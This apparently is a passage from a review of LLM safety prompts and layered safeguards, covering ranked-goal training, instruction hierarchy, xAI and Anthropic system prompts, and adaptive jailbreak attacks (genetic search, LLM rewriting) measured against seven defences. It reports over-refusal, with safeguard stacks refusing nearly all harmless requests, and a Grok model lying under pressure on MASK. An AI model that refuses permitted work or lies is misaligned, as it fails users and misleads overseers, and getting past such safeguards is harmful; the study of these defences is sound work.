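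| Request | Ranking in the prompt | Answer to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Safety above helpfulness | A refusal |
| Harmful | Helpfulness above safety | A harmful answer |
| Harmless | Either, chosen at random | A helpful answer |

For example, the model learns to refuse a request for a phishing email when the prompt prioritises safety, and to write the email when the prompt prioritises helpfulness. A request for a recipe gets the same useful answer under either ranking because safety and helpfulness don't conflict.

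ChatGPT wrote the refusals, and Vicuna-13B wrote the harmful answers. ChatGPT also wrote a short analysis of how the request in each example related to the ranking. The model learned to produce this analysis before its answer.

The training loss has one part for each row of the table:

L = − average log P(harmful answer, analysis | harmful request, helpfulness first)
− average log P(refusal, analysis | harmful request, safety first)
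− average log P(helpful answer, analysis | harmless request, either ranking)

Lowering the loss makes all three kinds of answer more likely under the right ranking. After training, the developer can replace the long prompt with a short instruction to put safety first, although the model still writes the analysis.

Training includes both rankings because a model can ignore an instruction that never changes. If every training prompt said to put safety first, the model could learn to refuse harmful requests without learning what the instruction meant. When the ranking varies and the correct answer changes with it, the model has to use the instruction to predict the answer.

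### What the training achieved

The researchers compared this method with two simpler kinds of fine-tuning. One used only harmless requests and helpful answers, and the other added jailbroken requests with refusals, but no ranking. They tested the models on the same 1,000 attempts they had used for the prompts. They also removed parts of their method to see which ones mattered.

| Training | Llama-2-13B: ASR | Llama-2-7B: ASR |
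|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests only | 71.0% | 69.6% |
| Refusals added | 20.3% | 18.7% |
| Ranked goals | 6.6% | 4.6% |
| Ranked goals without the harmful answers | 8.0% | 7.0% |
| Ranked goals without the analysis | 14.4% | 15.1% |

Ordinary refusal training accounts for most of the reduction. On the larger model, it lowered the attack success rate by about 51 percentage points, and ranked goals lowered it by another 14.

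Adding ranked goals to refusal training helped mainly against unfamiliar attacks. The training jailbreaks mostly used role-play or claimed special privileges, and refusal training alone stopped every privilege attack on the larger model. But attacks that reformatted the request still succeeded 48.8% of the time, and suffixes found by automated search succeeded 43.8% of the time. Training with ranked goals cut these rates to 13.1% and 6.3%.

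The written analysis seems to matter more than the contrast between rankings. On the larger model, removing the harmful answers raised the attack success rate by 1.4 points, while removing the analysis raised it by 7.8. Without the analysis, attacks that reformatted the request succeeded 48.8% of the time, as often as after refusal training. A rule about priorities may help little unless the model first works out what the user is asking for.

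When Zhang and colleagues trained the larger model on plain harmful requests without any jailbreaks, the attack success rate was 56.8% after refusal training and 34.0% after training with ranked goals, so ranked goals generalised better than refusals alone. The rate fell below 10% when jailbreaks made up just 3% of the training data.

Training did not clearly beat the handwritten prompts. Meta's Llama-2-13B chat model had an ASR of 21.0% on the same attempts, which fell to 4.8% with the self-reminder and 2.5% with the goal-prioritisation prompt. The model trained on ranked goals had an ASR of 6.6%. The comparison is unequal because Meta's safety training was much more extensive than fine-tuning on 500 harmful requests, but it suggests that a developer who already has a well-trained chat model can get similar protection from a prompt.

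The stronger argument for training is about helpfulness. On the VicunaEval questions, the goal-prioritisation prompt lowered the chat model's win rate from 91.3% to 73.8%. The model trained on ranked goals scored 85.0%, the same as a model fine-tuned only on harmless requests. However, these questions are a poor test of over-refusal.

### The risk of teaching a model to comply

Training on both rankings trains the model to give harmful answers when told to put helpfulness first. Anyone who can change the developer's instruction, including every user of a downloadable model, could ask for those answers directly.

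A user of a hosted service cannot change the developer's text, but can write the opposite ranking of goals in a message. The model would then receive two rankings, and the training data that Zhang and colleagues describe has no examples showing which one to follow. They tested prompts that reverse the ranking, but only on ChatGPT with the handwritten defence, not on the trained models.

Leaving out the harmful answers would remove this lesson, but it would also raise the attack success rate (ASR) by 1.4 points on the larger model and 2.4 on the smaller one. That looks like a good trade for most developers, at least until someone shows that the trained models ignore users who try to reverse the ranking.

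### Ranking who gives the instruction

A model can avoid this confusion if it ranks the sources of its instructions as well as its goals. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained a model to prioritise the developer's system message over the user's messages, and both over text from tools or web pages. *Goal-Conditioned DPO* (2025) uses direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, to teach it to follow the system prompt when the user's message conflicts with it.

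Such training should help a handwritten safety prompt, because the model would give less weight to a user's order to ignore the prompt. The benefit could depend on where the developer's software puts the text. A self-reminder wrapped around the user's message may sit inside the user's turn, where a model trained on this hierarchy could treat it as the user's own words. The same sentence would rank higher in the system message.

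However, ranking instructions by source cannot help a model recognise disguised harm. The uneven results of the short priority prompt in *Break Me If You Can* may therefore reflect two different failures, because a model may disregard the rule or fail to notice that it applies. A test with harmless conflicts would separate them. For example, if the system prompt requires answers in French and the user demands English, a model that answers in English has not followed the ranking, regardless of how well it recognises harm.

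## How are safety prompts used alongside other safeguards?

A company that serves its own model can train it to refuse, give it safety instructions in the system prompt and screen requests with a separate classifier. Anthropic and xAI both publish documents about the text they add to prompts. These documents show that safety prompts are widely used but contain very little evidence of how much a prompt contributes once the other safeguards are in place.

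### Safety text in Anthropic's and xAI's products

Anthropic starts every conversation in its Claude apps with a system prompt. Its documentation page *System prompts* gives one version of the core text for each current model. The text supplies up-to-date information and encourages certain behaviours, such as discussing topics factually. Some of it is unrelated to safety, such as the detailed rules in one published prompt on when to use bullet points.

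The safety instructions change from one model to the next. According to daily.dev, a news aggregator for programmers, the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 greatly expanded the section on child safety and added guidance on disordered eating. Anthropic does not apply these prompts to its API, so a company that builds on Claude has to write its own.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, has used something much closer to a self-reminder. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a fixed prefix that reminds the model of the company's safety policy before every conversation in the API. If a customer supplies a system message, xAI adds it after the prefix. The customer can impose further restrictions, such as a ban on adult content, and xAI describes training a model to obey added instructions only when they do not violate the policy.

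Grok 4's prompt includes a warning about jailbreaks and a policy that tells the model to decline requests showing clear intent to cause severe harm, such as violent crime or hacking. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that both additions greatly reduced harmful answers, and that the model reasoned explicitly about the policy before it refused. Zhang and colleagues' prompt asks for a similar analysis, but a reasoning model can produce one without a template.

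### What the published figures show

The table gives xAI's results for four models. xAI ran the AgentHarm tasks without jailbreaks, and the AgentDojo attacks are prompt injections. The Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 figures are for the versions that reason before answering.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Answered with a jailbreak in the user's message | AgentHarm tasks carried out | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded |
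|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (API) | 0% | 0% | 14% | 2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 7% | 2% | 14% | 5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0% | 1% | 30% | 33% |

xAI published these figures for Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast only with the safety prompt in place. The whole system refused nearly everything in the chat tests, but the figures don't show how much of this was due to the prompt.

An outside test suggests that Grok 4 had a lot to gain from a system prompt. SplxAI, which sells security testing for AI systems, found that Grok 4 without a system prompt scored 0.42% on the company's safety rubric, compared with 18.04% for GPT-4o. That result can't serve as the missing baseline, because SplxAI used its own tests and scoring and had a commercial interest in finding weaknesses.

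The zeros in the table also need correcting. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the earlier refusal tests mistakenly included only English prompts. The test set also contains Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian prompts, and Grok 4.1's 7% covers all six languages.

Grok 4.1 answered fewer harmful requests with jailbreaks than without them. The jailbreaks in xAI's test set evidently did not help attackers against this model, so the 2% figure is weak evidence of how it would handle effective jailbreaks.

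xAI did publish one comparison with and without an added instruction, but it concerned honesty. On MASK, a test that pressures a model to contradict its own beliefs, Grok 4 Fast lied in 47% of cases. This fell to 21% when xAI added a few sentences telling the model to answer truthfully and to correct the record if asked for false information. With reasoning switched off, the rate fell only from 63% to 54%.

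The larger drop with reasoning fits the idea that a model applies an instruction better when it can first work out what the instruction requires. However, the added text comes close to describing the test. It is also unclear whether customers got the benefit, because xAI reports in the same document both that it had implemented this kind of instruction in Grok 4 Fast and that the deployed prompt did not contain one.

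### From the prompt into training

By April 2026, xAI was teaching its refusal policy through training. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes fine-tuning the model on examples that reason about the policy, then applying reinforcement learning on both harmful and harmless requests. Grok 4.20 did much worse than its predecessors on the two agent tests, but the models differed in too many other ways to attribute this to where the policy was placed.

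Grok 4.20 also became better at following system prompts, including harmful ones. xAI used an automated tool to build scenarios designed to elicit help with misuse. In the agent scenarios, Grok 4.20 violated the rules 18% of the time, and 32% when the system prompt encouraged misuse. Grok 4's rate was 16% in both conditions. A good safety instruction works better on a model that follows its system prompt closely, but such a model is also easier to misuse for anyone who controls that prompt. In xAI's chat test, though, jailbreaks placed in the system message almost never worked on Grok 4.20, so the danger may be greater for agents.

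xAI now operates as SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* describes a combination of safety training, system prompts and, in some products, filters for the most severe kinds of harm. The system prompts steer the model towards honesty, discourage needless refusals and draw attention to possible weapons misuse. With its production safeguards, Grok 4.6 complied with 0.04% of a standard set of jailbreaks, 3.9% of the StrongREJECT set and 1.0% of long multi-turn attacks. SpaceXAI did not test the system with the prompt removed, so these results cannot show whether it is still needed.

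### How much can a second safeguard add?

Developers often justify combining safeguards on the grounds that one may catch what another misses. How often this happens depends on whether the safeguards fail on the same inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed express this with a standard identity. Let p₁ be the attack success rate (ASR) with only the first safeguard, p₂ the ASR with only the second, and ρ the correlation between their failures. If an attack must get past both:

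joint ASR = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When the safeguards fail independently, ρ is zero and the joint ASR equals the first term. The second term raises the joint ASR when inputs that defeat one safeguard also tend to defeat the other.

Suppose that 20% of attacks get past a safety prompt and 10% get past a guard model, a separate model that classifies requests or answers as safe or unsafe. If their failures are independent, 0.20 × 0.10, or 2%, get past both. The square root in the second term is 0.12, so a correlation of 0.5 adds six percentage points:

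joint ASR = 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.08

In that case, adding the prompt to the guard model lowers the ASR only from 10% to 8%. With these two rates, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.67. At that maximum, every attack that defeats the guard model also defeats the prompt, so adding the prompt does not lower the ASR.

The identity applies when both safeguards face the same input. Researchers usually attack each defence separately, so the inputs that defeat them may be quite different, whereas an attacker facing the combined system would look for a single input that gets past both. A prompt can also change the answer that a guard model later checks, in which case the guard model's standalone success rate no longer applies.

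### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how seven safeguards performed separately and together on Vicuna-7B, using 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. One safeguard was their system prompt encouraging the model to begin its responses with a refusal. The paper does not include the prompt's wording, so it is uncertain how closely the prompt resembled a self-reminder.

The guard model was an 8-billion-parameter classifier that checked both the request and the answer. A perturbation defence based on SmoothLLM followed the majority of Vicuna's answers to altered copies of the request. The other four were a filter for improbable text, a statistical check for odd tokens and two probes (simple classifiers applied to the model's hidden states).

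The researchers ran two kinds of adaptive attack against each safeguard. In one, a genetic search recombined sentences from a fixed pool to build a persuasive frame around the request. In the other, a language model read Vicuna's reply and rewrote its own prompt. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for the undefended model and three of the safeguards, with each figure based on 300 attempts.

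| Safeguard | Plain requests | Genetic search | Rewriting by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 74% | 22% |
| Refusal prompt | 3% | 75% | 7% |
| Perturbation defence | 3% | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | 0% | 3% | 19% |

The guard model stopped nearly all the attacks from the genetic search, which had succeeded against the prompt. Against the rewriting attack, the prompt had the lowest ASR of the seven safeguards, and the guard model did little better than no defence. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the guard model classified the genetic search's framing sentences as a jailbreak, whereas the language model used in the rewriting attack could reword the request until it seemed harmless.

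The prompt's good result is uncertain because the rewriting attack tried a median of only 24 candidates per request, compared with 720 for the genetic search. A longer rewriting attack might also have defeated the prompt. However, the number of candidates cannot explain why the rewriting attack defeated the guard model more often than the genetic search did.

The best argument for using the prompt and the guard model together is that they have opposite weaknesses. If their failures were independent, the joint ASR under the rewriting attack would be 0.07 × 0.19, or about 1.3%. Under the genetic search it would be 0.75 × 0.03, or about 2.3%, hardly better than the guard model alone. These figures are only illustrative, because Alotaibi and Ahmed did not test the two together, and an attacker could adapt to both at once.

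The genetic search succeeded 76% of the time against the safety prompt combined with one of the probes, compared with 73% against that probe alone. The attack success rate was 57% against all six safeguards other than the guard model together, and 65% against the best of the six alone. Seven of 300 attempts succeeded against the full stack, including the guard model, and nine succeeded against the guard model alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

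### Can separate results predict the combined system?

A developer might estimate the attack success rate (ASR) of a combined system without attacking it, by counting the requests that defeated every safeguard in separate tests. For the six safeguards without the guard model, this method predicted an ASR of 47%, ten points below the measured rate. For the prompt and the probe, it predicted 67%, about nine points too low.

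Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but randomness in the search could explain much of it. Two runs against the undefended model each succeeded on about 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62 between them. By the identity, both runs would succeed on about 67% of requests, which matches the prediction for the prompt and the probe, although no safeguard was involved. Counting only requests on which the attack succeeds in two separate runs therefore makes any defence look stronger than it is.

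The same randomness makes it hard to tell whether two safeguards share a weakness. Excluding the guard model, the correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, and none was clearly higher than the correlation between two attacks on the undefended model. Most of the overlap arose because some harmful requests are more likely to be answered than others, whatever the safeguard.

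### The false refusals of a stack

Each added safeguard can block harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful ones, and 400 from OR-Bench, a set designed to provoke over-refusal.

| System | Matched requests refused | OR-Bench requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna without safeguards | 8% | 16% |
| Guard model | 26% | 35% |
| Refusal prompt | 39% | 86% |
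| All seven safeguards | 83% | 99.5% |

The prompt caused more false refusals than any other single safeguard. The complete stack of safeguards refused 57 more of the 100 matched requests than the guard model alone, without measurably improving protection against the genetic search.

The safeguards clearly interacted. Tested separately, they refused 60 of the matched harmless requests between them, while the stack refused those 60 and 23 others. These requests involved no attack search, and the gap was the same in all three runs, so chance in the attack cannot explain it. The researchers point out that the prompt changes the model's instructions while the perturbation defence changes the request, and that together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone.

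### Do these results apply to newer models?

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7B chat, which had much more safety training than Vicuna. The genetic search succeeded 14.7% of the time without a defence, 5.3% with the refusal prompt and 1.3% with the guard model. The prompt helped here against the kind of attack that had defeated it on Vicuna.

Combining the safety prompt with the other five safeguards, but not the guard model, gave an attack success rate of 6.3%, no better than the prompt alone. All seven together stopped all 300 attempts but also refused all 500 harmless requests. Llama-2 had already refused half of the matched requests and 88% of the OR-Bench set without any added safeguards, so there was little room to measure how much each safeguard increased refusals.

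Both models date from 2023 and the tests covered only single-turn attacks, so the exact rates are unlikely to apply to current systems. In SpaceXAI's internal cybersecurity test, for example, Grok 4.6 with its standard safeguards on refused none of the harmless tasks and complied with 6.9% of the requests it was meant to refuse. Those tasks may have been easier to recognise as harmless than OR-Bench's, but the result suggests that a layered system does not have to refuse most harmless requests.

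The dependence on the attack is more likely to persist, because a prompt and a guard model still work in different ways. A developer who already has a guard model can measure what the prompt adds by attacking the complete system with and without the prompt, letting the attacker adapt each time, and running the same harmless requests through both versions. For an agent, the test should also measure the extra computation, since Mia and colleagues note that a defence's overhead can recur at every step of planning, tool use and checking.
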